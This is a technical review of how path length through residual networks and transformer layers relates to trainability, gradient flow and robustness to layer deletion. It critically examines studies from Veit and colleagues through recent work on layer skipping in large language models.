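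Both scalings made deep networks trainable without normalization, and $1/\sqrt n$ did better, especially at 1,000 blocks. Dherin and Munn suggest that $1/n$ may suppress the higher-order terms too strongly. This fits the results, but they did not measure how much the terms of each order contributed after training. The 1,000-block networks were half as wide as the others, to save memory, so part of the drop from 100 to 1,000 blocks may come from the smaller width. In a separate sweep with 16 blocks, training diverged for every $\lambda$ above $1/\sqrt n$.

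The $1/\sqrt L$ scaling also has theoretical support. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes the training of linear residual networks, which closely resemble the illustration. With updates scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, the training dynamics approach a definite limit as depth goes to infinity, and the best learning rate barely changes with depth. Without the scaling, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude.

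Results for language models favor $1/L$ instead. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained pre-norm transformers with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. At 32 layers, the validation loss (lower is better) was 2.286 with $1/L$ scaling, 2.326 with $1/\sqrt L$ and 2.302 with no depth scaling. At 179 layers, the corresponding losses were 2.330, 2.417 and 2.386. They attribute the difference to how much each block's weights change during training. Under $1/\sqrt L$, these changes shrink as the network gets deeper, until the block responds almost linearly to them. Under $1/L$, they stay large enough for the nonlinear part of the response to matter.

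*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) proposes that the right scaling factor depends on the number of layers in each block: $1/\sqrt L$ for one layer and $1/L$ for two or more. Its tests on GPT-2-style transformers agree with this. But Dherin and Munn's networks had two convolutional layers per block and still did better with $1/\sqrt n$, so the number of layers per block can't be the whole explanation. Those networks also had no normalization and were trained with a different optimizer.

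In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) describe a trade-off in existing scalings, which either let each block learn as much as possible or preserve the diversity that comes from random differences between the stream's channels. They propose to keep both by keeping the stream's width proportional to the product of the blocks' hidden width and the depth as networks grow.

No one could have predicted from the calculation for random weights that $1/L$ would work best in language models. Dey and colleagues point out that any scaling of $1/\sqrt L$ or smaller keeps the residual stream stable at initialization. In the illustration, $1/L$ gives 54 blocks a mean path length of 0.02, so almost none of the signal passes through any block before training.

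### The rank-collapse theorem

Size is not the only thing that a long path can lose. Dong and colleagues proved that attention layers without skip connections or MLPs quickly make all token vectors alike, so that the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. They measure how far the vectors are from being identical by subtracting the best single shared vector from every row and taking the size $r$ of what is left. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

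$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the combined size of each head's weight matrices. The depth $L$ appears in the exponent of an exponent, which is why the collapse is called doubly exponential. For example, if $c=1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than 0.00000001 after three.

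The powers of three arise because differences between tokens enter each attention layer three times. They enter the scores twice, through the query and the key. If the differences are small, every position has nearly the same attention weights and receives nearly the same average of the values. The differences enter a third time through the values themselves, so each layer turns $r$ into at most $c\,r^3$. This guarantees shrinkage only when $c\,r^2$ is below 1. With $c=1$ and $r_0=2$, the bound grows to 8 and then 512, which is too large to be useful. Dong and colleagues still saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range. When they removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, the token vectors rapidly became alike.

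Dong and colleagues infer that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. This is reasonable because a path of length $l$ goes through $l$ attention layers in a row, as in a network without skips. Everett found a related effect in random MLP networks, where the Jacobian loses directions in each block and skip connections restore them.

But the theorem does not prove the inference. In a network with skips, the attention weights along a long path are computed from the full stream, whose token vectors have not collapsed. Repeated averaging can still make tokens alike, but similar tokens no longer lead to more similar attention weights, and that feedback is what produces the doubly exponential rate. Dong and colleagues' upper bound for networks with skips is too large to be informative, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open problem. The theorem also concerns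 differences between tokens, not the size of a path's output, so a long path could add the same large vector at every position and still change the model's predictions. Many long paths could also matter together even if each one contributes little.

Later work, which Everett reviews, found that with layer normalization, token vectors can settle into stable states of any rank, and that with skip connections, the outcome depends on the value and output matrices. Alman and Song (2025) found that small weights can make a network equivalent to a single attention layer even when skip connections preserve the rank. Direct tests of isolated paths, which Dong and colleagues also ran, are better evidence about trained models than the theorem is.

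### From random weights to trained networks

Training can change which path lengths contribute most. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, modeled the total weight of paths of length $r$ as the number of such paths times $\beta^r$, where $\beta$ here measures the scale of the network's weights. In a deep network, the most heavily weighted paths pass through a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the layers, the same formula as for adding sizes above. That share is 9% for $\beta = 0.1$, 33% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 67% for $\beta = 2$. They argue that $\beta$ starts below 1 and grows during training, so short paths dominate at first and longer ones gain weight later. In a 10-layer network trained on artificial data, the learned scales grew as predicted. However, the theory relies on strong simplifications, and one small network is weak evidence about residual networks in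 general.

De and Smith also trained networks whose multipliers started at exactly zero, so that at first only the path that skips all blocks contributed. These networks reached 94.3% accuracy at 1,000 layers. Their mean path length before training was zero, which doesn't describe the trained classifier.

Training mainly breaks the assumption that blocks are independent. A later block can learn to read the directions that an earlier block writes in, which makes the path through both much larger than the product of their average sizes. It can also learn to cancel the earlier block's output. The dot products between paths then no longer average to zero, and both rules for adding paths may fail. Everett reports that the assumptions behind the path argument held up in tests on two GPT-2 models, including after training, so the random-weight picture may remain a useful approximation for some models.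 But it gives averages over random matrices, and cannot show which components communicate or whether a large contribution affects the prediction.

In the trained image network of Veit and colleagues, paths about 5 to 17 blocks long carried most of the gradient. Adding sizes gives 10.2, which is within that range, and adding squared sizes gives 3.6, which is below it. But a trained network need not match either calculation.

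## Gradient measurements and networks trained only on short paths

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient flows along paths of each length in their trained 54-block image network and concluded that training needs only fairly short paths. The measurement was sound, but the conclusion depends on how one adds up the paths and on what one can infer about a network's function from a gradient.

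### Gradients along single paths

Training computes gradients by starting from the error at the output and working back through the network. At each block the signal splits. One part passes back through $f$, the other goes along the skip connection, and the two are then added. Veit and colleagues isolated single paths on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They ran a batch of training images forward through the whole network.
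2. They picked $k$ of the 54 blocks at random.
3. On the way back, they sent the gradient only through $f$ at those $k$ blocks and only along the skip connection at the others.
4. They recorded the size of the gradient that reached the input.

They took 1,000 such measurements for each path length. Each one follows a single term of the Jacobian's path expansion, so this step involves no approximation.

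The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as paths got longer, but short paths are rare. There are 54 paths of length 1 and about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ of length 27. To find the total gradient from each path length, Veit and colleagues multiplied the mean gradient size at that length by the number of paths. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Their abstract gives the range as 10 to 34 layers because each block contains two convolutional layers.

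A simple model comes close to this result. Suppose going through a block, rather than around it, multiplies the gradient by a constant $r$. Paths of length $k$ then have a total weight of $\binom{54}{k}r^k$. With $r = 0.256$, which means each block on a path cuts the gradient to about a quarter, the mean length is 11 blocks, and 97% of the weight falls between 5 and 17.

If $r$ were the same for every block, path length would add nothing to the layer gap as a measure of distance. The mean path between two blocks would always pass through about a fifth of the blocks in between, so both measures would rank all pairs in the same order. The two rankings can differ only if some blocks pass on more gradient than others. Veit and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen blocks, so their results don't show whether some blocks did.

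### Whether path gradients cancel

Multiplying the number of paths of each length by their mean gradient size gives the size of their summed gradient only if all the path gradients point the same way. If they don't, the method overstates the contribution of the lengths with the most paths. If squared sizes add instead, the weight becomes $\binom{54}{k}r^{2k}$, and the same $r$ gives a mean length of 3.3 blocks rather than 11.

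The calculation for an untrained pre-norm network gave means of 10.2 and 3.6 under the same two rules, so the trained network was close to what random weights would produce under either rule. The two matches are not independent evidence, because both means follow from how fast the gradient shrinks along a path.

There is good reason to add squares for untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) defined a path more finely, as a choice of one neuron in each layer, and showed that any two different paths are uncorrelated when the weights are random. They found that the gradient of a residual network with $L$ blocks and no normalization has variance $2^L$, which is one unit for each of the $2^L$ paths through whole blocks. If the path gradients all pointed the same way, the variance would be $4^L$.

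Balduzzi and colleagues also compared the gradients that a network produces for different inputs. In plain networks, the correlation between them halves with every layer, until the gradients look like random noise. They called this shattering. In residual networks without normalization, the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, and a path expansion accounts for this number. Each block on a path halves the correlation, while a skip connection preserves it, so averaging over all paths gives

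$$\frac{1}{2^L}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{L}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^k = \left(\frac34\right)^L$$

The gradient that different inputs share thus comes disproportionately from short paths. This matters because a training step averages the gradient over a batch, which tends to cancel the parts that differ between inputs. With the same halving, the pre-norm calculation for 54 blocks gives the shared part a mean path length of 2.0, down from 3.6.

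These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Veit and colleagues did not measure the angles between path gradients in their trained network, so the correct rule for that network is unknown. One could find it without sampling paths by multiplying every block's backward signal by a number $t$. The total gradient then becomes a polynomial in $t$, and the coefficient of $t^k$ is the sum of all path gradients of length $k$, including any cancellation.

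Veit and colleagues also suggested that very deep networks still need short paths to train. Balduzzi and colleagues found a counterexample. They set the initial weights of a plain network so that its nonlinear functions canceled out and it started as a linear function, which has the same gradient for every input. Networks of up to 198 layers initialized this way trained about as well on CIFAR-10 as comparable residual networks, although every path in them passed through every layer.

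### Gradient and function

A path can affect the output while carrying almost no gradient. Suppose a block computes tanh, which levels off at 1 for large inputs. Given the input 10, the block adds almost exactly 1 to the stream, but its slope there is less than 0.00000001. Removing the block would change the output by about 1, even though the measured gradient through it would be close to zero.

The gradient along a short path also depends on the rest of the network. Veit and colleagues ran all 54 blocks forward before tracing a path back, so the gradient along a five-block path differs from the gradient of a separate five-block network. For these reasons, the range of 5 to 17 blocks describes the training signal but does not establish how many steps the classifier uses to recognize an image.

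### Training on a random subset of blocks

To check their conclusion, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks out of 54 in each batch. Path lengths in a 23-block network center on 11.5, which matches the middle of the range they had found. This network had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

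This is good evidence that a network can reach this accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any gradient from paths longer than 23 blocks. It is weaker evidence for the range of 5 to 17 blocks. The match was based on the number of paths, but long paths carry less gradient in a 23-block network too. If each block again cut the gradient to a quarter, the mean path length, weighted by gradient size, would be about 5.

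The test also doesn't show that the finished classifier relies on short paths, because the classifier used all 54 blocks on test images. Each block then received a sum of far more updates than during training, and paths of up to 54 blocks could contribute to the output.

Dropping blocks during training can itself improve accuracy, which could hide a loss from missing long paths. Veit and colleagues' procedure resembles stochastic depth, a training method introduced shortly before in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016). This method skips blocks at random for each batch, rarely near the input and half the time at the last block. A 54-block network trains with about 40 blocks on average. At test time, the network uses every block and multiplies each block's update by the probability that the block was active in training. On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth lowered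 the error from 6.41% to 5.25%.

Huang and colleagues attributed the gain from stochastic depth partly to stronger gradients in early layers, and the gradient in the first block was larger throughout training. They also saw the method as training many networks of different depths at once. Their results do not imply that training needs short networks, because the method worked even better with 1,202 layers, where it reached 4.91% error on CIFAR-10 while training about 450 blocks at a time. On ImageNet, which is much harder than CIFAR-10, it brought no gain, with an error of 21.98% compared with 21.78% without it.

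A loss of depth would also be hard to detect on CIFAR-10. *Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) reports that ordinary residual networks had a median error of 6.27% with 33 blocks and 6.02% with 54, over five runs each. A training method that wasted the additional 21 blocks might therefore raise the error by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### Shallow networks with many branches

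Abdi and Nahavandi tested the idea of short paths by building networks that had no long ones. They put several update functions side by side in each block and added all their outputs to the stream. This creates many more paths without making any of them longer. All the networks below have 1.7 million parameters:

| Network | Longest path, in blocks | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 23 branches | 3 | 7.37% |
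| 14 layers, 10 branches | 6 | 6.42% |
| 30 layers, 4 branches | 14 | 5.89% |
| 110 layers, 1 branch (published results) | 54 | 6.37–6.61% |
| 110 layers, 1 branch (Abdi and Nahavandi's own runs) | 54 | 6.02% |

The 14-layer network, which had no path longer than six blocks, matched the published results for 110 layers but was 0.4 points behind the 110-layer networks that Abdi and Nahavandi trained themselves. Some depth was clearly useful, since an 8-layer network with four branches had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer network with the same number of parameters. Abdi and Nahavandi estimated that, for this dataset and type of block, extra branches help more than extra depth once a network has about 20 layers.

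The paper presents this result as support for the view that deep residual networks behave like collections of shallow ones. The result shows that a shallow network can do the task nearly as well, but the 110-layer network may do it differently, since two networks can reach the same accuracy by different computations.

In *Wider or Deeper*, Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) repeated the gradient measurement on ResNets with 101, 110 and 152 layers, and long paths again carried much less gradient than short ones. The gradient was more even across path lengths in their own wide network with 17 blocks, so not all residual networks show the rapid decay. The wide network also made fewer errors on ImageNet than their 152-layer ResNet (19.2% against 21.8%), but it ran at less than half the speed, so its advantage may not be due to the more even gradients.

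Wu and colleagues used "effective depth" for the number of blocks a gradient can pass through before it vanishes, and argued that networks deeper than this are no longer trained as a whole. A 20-layer version of their design classified images better than the 152-layer ResNet. Depth mattered more when they adapted networks to label every pixel of an image, where the 20-layer version did worse than a 101-layer ResNet.

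### Changes during training

Veit and colleagues measured a network that had finished training, so their result doesn't cover earlier stages. Littwin and Wolf's theory predicts a shift toward longer paths during training. They proposed that once the short paths have little left to learn, most of the remaining gradient comes from longer paths. In their account, this gradient increases the scale factors that batch normalization applies to the blocks' outputs, and larger factors give longer paths more weight. In their experiment without batch normalization, the weights themselves grew.

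The derivation of the mechanism covers only a network with a single skip connection. The idea is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the path measurement at several points during training.

### The curse of depth in language models

The image networks in these studies were small, most with about two million parameters. Later work examined gradients in large language models, where the design of the normalization step matters more. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the name "curse of depth" to the finding that nearly half the layers of such models contribute less than expected. It attributes this to the pre-norm design, in which late blocks approach the identity function as the residual stream grows, much as De and Smith found for batch normalization in untrained image networks. Nearly all the gradient then passes through the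 skip connection, unless the late blocks' own derivatives grow to match.

Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of Llama-2-7B's blocks and found them closer to the identity in deeper blocks. If this holds, $r$ falls with depth, so the same layer gap corresponds to shorter paths late in the model than early on, as in the calculation for untrained pre-norm networks. Path length would then be more informative than the layer gap. However, they averaged each Jacobian over tokens. Entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others cancel in the average, so a block can look closer to the identity than it is for any single token.

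The abstract describes the variance of the stream as growing exponentially with depth, but the proof only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential. The proof uses a recursion in which each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$. If this relation is treated as exact, the variance grows with the square of depth, which is far slower than exponential growth. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the deeper layers rose mainly after the first 2,000 training steps and reached about 175 in the last layer, so most of the growth came from training rather than from the initial weights.

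As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiplied the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. This kept the variance to about 25 in the 130-million-parameter model. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. They attribute the gain to deeper layers contributing more. Yet in the random-weight calculation for 54 blocks, the same change shortens the mean path from 3.6 to about 1.5, because it makes late updates smaller. If late layers do contribute more in the trained models, that must be a result of training.

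The remedy did not work in much deeper models. In tests with up to 512 layers, *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. A pre-norm model can therefore benefit from far more layers than one would expect if its gradient comes mostly through short paths.

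## Deleting, skipping and reordering layers

Removing a block from a trained network shows the effect of losing its whole contribution, which a gradient cannot show. Veit and colleagues deleted one block's update at a time from their 54-block image network, kept its skip connection, and tested the network on CIFAR-10 without retraining. For most blocks, the error did not noticeably change. Deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution raised the error modestly. A 66-block network for ImageNet gave similar results.

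When Veit and colleagues deleted any one layer from a plain 15-layer VGG network, its error rose to about 90%, which is chance level. They explain the contrast with residual networks by counting paths. Deleting a layer breaks VGG's only path, whereas deleting a residual block leaves half of the $2^{54}$ paths intact. But path counts can't fully explain the results, because every block lies on exactly half the paths and some blocks matter more than others. A simpler possible cause of VGG's failure is that each layer learned to process the previous layer's output, and after a deletion the next layer receives a vector with a different meaning. The failure therefore doesn't show that recognizing an image takes 15 steps.

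### Which paths survive a deletion

A path survives if it passes through none of the deleted blocks. After deleting $d$ of $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}$$

For the 54-block network, this gives:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
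| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | less than 0.000001% |
| All lengths together | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Veit and colleagues state that ten deletions reduce the number of paths to roughly $10^{-6}$ of the original. The correct figure is $2^{-10}$, or about $10^{-3}$, and it takes 20 deletions to reach $10^{-6}$.

Deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance, but the number of mistakes more than tripled. With 20 blocks deleted, performance dropped severely. They argue that the network still works after ten deletions because many paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which carry most of the gradient, remain. But only 8% of the paths in the middle of that range survive. If each block on a path cuts the gradient to about a quarter, as in the simple model that fits their measurements, and the sizes of path gradients add, ten deletions leave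 $1.256^{-10}$, or about 10%, of the total. The network still classified about 80% of the images correctly, so something other than the number of remaining paths must make it this robust.

Veit and colleagues found that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, and they take this as a sign that the network acts like an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer. This is weak evidence when the deletions are random. If one block were essential and the other 53 useless, deleting $k$ random blocks would remove the essential one with probability $k/54$, so the average error would also rise smoothly.

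Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks. The error again rose smoothly as the order changed more, and many new orders raised it only a little. The blocks must therefore depend on one another to some extent, since fully independent blocks would give the same result in any order. Training with stochastic depth, which skips blocks at random, made the network only slightly more tolerant of deletions.

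### Successive refinement of one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed a different explanation. An image network has several stages, and the resolution changes only between them. In their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks improve it. Deleting a block gives the next one a somewhat worse estimate of the same features, which it can still process. They also point out that Veit and colleagues swapped blocks only within a stage, so they didn't test whether an early stage could be swapped with a late one.

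A small example shows how this differs from an ensemble. Suppose the correct output is 10 and each block adds $f(x) = (10-x)/2$ to the stream $x$, which moves it halfway to 10. Starting from 0, three blocks give 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Without the first block, the other two give 5 and 7.5. The deleted block had added 5, but the output falls by only 1.25 because the later blocks make larger corrections. In an ensemble of three blocks that each add 2.9 whatever their input, deleting one lowers the output by 2.9.

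In general, deleting block $i$ changes the output by

$$-f_i(y_{i-1}) + \sum_{j>i}\big[f_j(y'_{j-1}) - f_j(y_{j-1})\big]$$

where $y'$ is the stream after the deletion. The first term is the missing update, and the sum is the response of the later blocks. An ensemble survives deletion because the first term is small compared with the total of all the votes. With refinement, the network survives because the second term makes up for most of the first. Measuring the output alone cannot distinguish the two.

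Greff and colleagues used a 50-layer network and 5,000 images to test their view that the blocks of a stage refine estimates of the same features. If they do, their errors should average zero and become less spread out from block to block. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread shrank in all four. However, if the stage's last output stands in for the unknown correct value, the spread would also shrink without refinement, because a sum of random updates gets closer to its final value as fewer updates remain.

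Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement as movement that lowers the loss, the error measure that training minimizes. For a small update $F(h)$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

so the loss falls when the update points against the gradient. In trained image networks, the updates did point partly against the gradient, especially in later blocks. This supports refinement but doesn't rule out an ensemble, because an independent vote for the correct class would also point against the gradient.

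Two of their other experiments are more informative. In one, they applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images. In the other, they trained 110-layer networks in which most blocks of a stage shared the same weights. Simple sharing worked badly, but with separate batch normalization for each block the error was 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Repeating the same block therefore helped, which we would not expect if each block contributed a fixed vote. An ordinary 110-layer network had a lower error, 6.13%, but three times as many parameters.

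Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new representations and later ones refine them. In a ten-block network with constant resolution, the first block changed the stream far more than the others did, and deleting it severely damaged performance. Deleting most of the later blocks had little effect.

### Deletion and swapping in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text. After they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbors, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when they deleted or swapped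 the first layer, or when they swapped the last two layers in Pythia.

Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues propose that models first combine tokens into words and names, then build features, turn these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpen the predictions. The models with more layers were more robust, but the researchers suspect that GPT-2's robustness also comes from its smaller layers and from training with dropout, which disables random parts of a network.

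In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The path expansion may explain why. If the layers were matrices $A$ and $B$, swapping them would change $I + A + B + BA$ into $I + A + B + AB$, while deleting $B$ would leave $I + A$. A swap keeps both single-layer paths and changes only the path through both layers. This suggests that paths through two neighboring layers matter less than paths through only one of them, or that the order of the two makes little difference.

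### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues measured how later layers respond to deleting a layer, which distinguishes refinement from independent votes. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

Csordás and colleagues first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. After the first few layers, the updates in the first half mostly pointed against the stream, which suggests they erased information. In the second half they pointed along it, which suggests they strengthened features already there. Csordás and colleagues caution that an update can do both at once and that features may overlap, so the angle is only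 a rough guide.

For the skipping test, they ran a prompt twice, once normally and once without layer $s$. Let $u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ be layer $l$'s update in the normal run and $\bar u_l$ its update in the other. The effect of skipping $s$ on a later layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar u_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

In the example where each block moves halfway to 10, skipping the first block doubles every later update, so the measure is 1. For blocks that always add 2.9, it is 0.

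Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. Late layers thus contribute to the output but depend little on one another. Csordás and colleagues say that these layers refine the prediction, but the small effects on later layers fit independent contributions better than successive corrections. These small effects are also relevant to path length. If skipping layer 50 barely changes layer 60's update, the paths through both layers contribute little to that update, unless large effects cancel. The effects are small partly because the updates are small relative to the residual stream, so removing one barely changes the next layer's input.

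**Current and future tokens.** Another version of the test skipped the layer only at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Csordás and colleagues infer that late layers do not compute intermediate results for later tokens to use. The effect must shrink somewhat with depth, since information from one position can reach another only through attention in a higher layer, and later layers have fewer layers above them. But layer 41 of 80 still has 39 above it, so this alone doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

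They also tracked how the prediction develops with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. From about the middle of the model onward, these intermediate predictions moved quickly toward the final one.

**Direct effects.** The skipping test includes every route from layer $s$ to layer $l$, while the test of direct effects changes only the later layer's input and does not pass the change on to other layers. For future tokens, only a few scattered and often non-adjacent pairs of layers interacted strongly, so the distance between two layers is a poor guide to whether the later one uses the earlier one's output. In Qwen 3 32B, a single layer gathered information from many earlier ones. Comparing the direct effect with the full effect of skipping could show how much influence travels through the layers in between,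 though only approximately, because the layers are nonlinear.

**Harder problems.** If a model solves a problem in steps, later steps should take place in later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on future tokens:

$$d = \sum_l l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

With 20 examples for each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. A separate test replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the middle of the model, including those needed for later steps.

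**Shallow and deep models.** Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But such a match would also appear if both streams changed gradually from describing the current token to predicting the next one. The result shows that the two models hold similar information at similar relative depths, but not whether they compute it in the same way. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models.

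Csordás and colleagues report the maximum effect of skipping a layer over all token positions and the ten math problems, to catch layers that matter only rarely. If the maximum for a late layer is small, its typical effect on these problems is small too, but a large maximum for an early layer may come from a single unusual token. The ten problems may still miss rare uses of late layers.

The pattern held in Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters and, less strongly, in smaller Qwen 3 models. It did not hold in Qwen 3 32B, where early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens. That model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

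### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these observations into numbers. They defined effective depth as the layer where a transition occurs and used three versions of it. One is the layer where updates switch from pointing against the stream to pointing along it. The other two use the logit lens: the layer where the difference from the final prediction, measured by KL divergence, falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens and the final five first exceeds 30%. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, effective depth as a share of all layers was:

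| Model | Layers | Update direction | Half of maximum difference | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The share measured by update direction stayed about the same as the models grew. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more layers that do not build new features. The logit-lens measures rose slightly with size and differed greatly from the first measure. In the three larger models, the top-five overlap did not pass 30% until about 95% of the way through the layers. So the likely next tokens were still changing near the end, unless the early readouts were misleading because the middle layers represent predictions differently.

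Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found no consistent increase in effective depth. They attribute the reasoning versions' better reasoning to longer text rather than more computation per token. On GSM8K, the update-direction measure was 65% for both the 14B base model and its reasoning version.

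They also found little change with difficulty when they compared everyday sentence completion, GSM8K and problems from a high-school math contest. But by update direction, effective depth in the three 14B models was 7 to 11 percentage points higher on GSM8K than on sentence completion, with no further increase on the contest problems. The measures can also fail, as when KL divergence gave the 1.5B reasoning model an effective depth of 7% on GSM8K and 89% on the contest problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures in particular are somewhat unstable.

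*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) partly contradicts the finding on difficulty. The study used short stories about families. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must complete the statement that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". The stories required two to ten such links, and every answer was a single token. In several of the larger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

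Curth and colleagues also replaced single vectors with ones from a run on a slightly altered story, to see when information moved between tokens. Models generally used more layers to combine information for longer stories. The effect was clearer after training on the task, especially when that training changed all the weights. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed this effect by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens. The studies also measure different things, since an answer can become readable at a later layer without any shift in the layer where updates change direction.

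The basic skipping pattern has been easier to reproduce. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in protein language models, as in text models, skipping many of the late layers barely changes later computation. ESM3 was an exception, as the layers with the weakest effects were mainly its earliest ones.

### Redundancy, short paths and unused depth

Researchers have used deletion results to argue that layers are redundant, that networks rely on short paths, and that models leave much of their depth unused. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

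Whether a network can do without a layer depends on the test. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared tests of models with parts removed. Performance fell least when the model only had to score given answers, more when it had to write an answer after seeing the options, and most when it had to write one without them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even one layer could sharply lower scores on GSM8K and a programming test, though some layers were dispensable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generating text, while early layers mattered most for assigning probabilities to given text. Small errors add up over a long answer. If a deletion changed 5% of a model's token choices at random, a 100-token answer would stay the same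 less than 1% of the time.

Redundancy also depends on which layers are removed together. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K score when no two skipped layers were adjacent, but only 40% when adjacent layers could be skipped. Both cases leave the same number of paths of each length, so the survival formula cannot explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that neighboring layers do similar work and can substitute for each other.

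Tolerance of deletion does not prove that paths are short. If each of 54 blocks halves the distance to the correct output, deleting ten of them raises the remaining error from $2^{-54}$ to $2^{-44}$ of the starting distance, which is still negligible. In the path expansion, each block on a path contributes a factor of $-\tfrac12$, and weighting paths by the absolute size of their terms gives a mean path length of 18. The long paths carry large terms that mostly cancel. The skipping results for Llama are better evidence of short paths, at least in the second half of the model, because they show directly that late layers respond little to one another.

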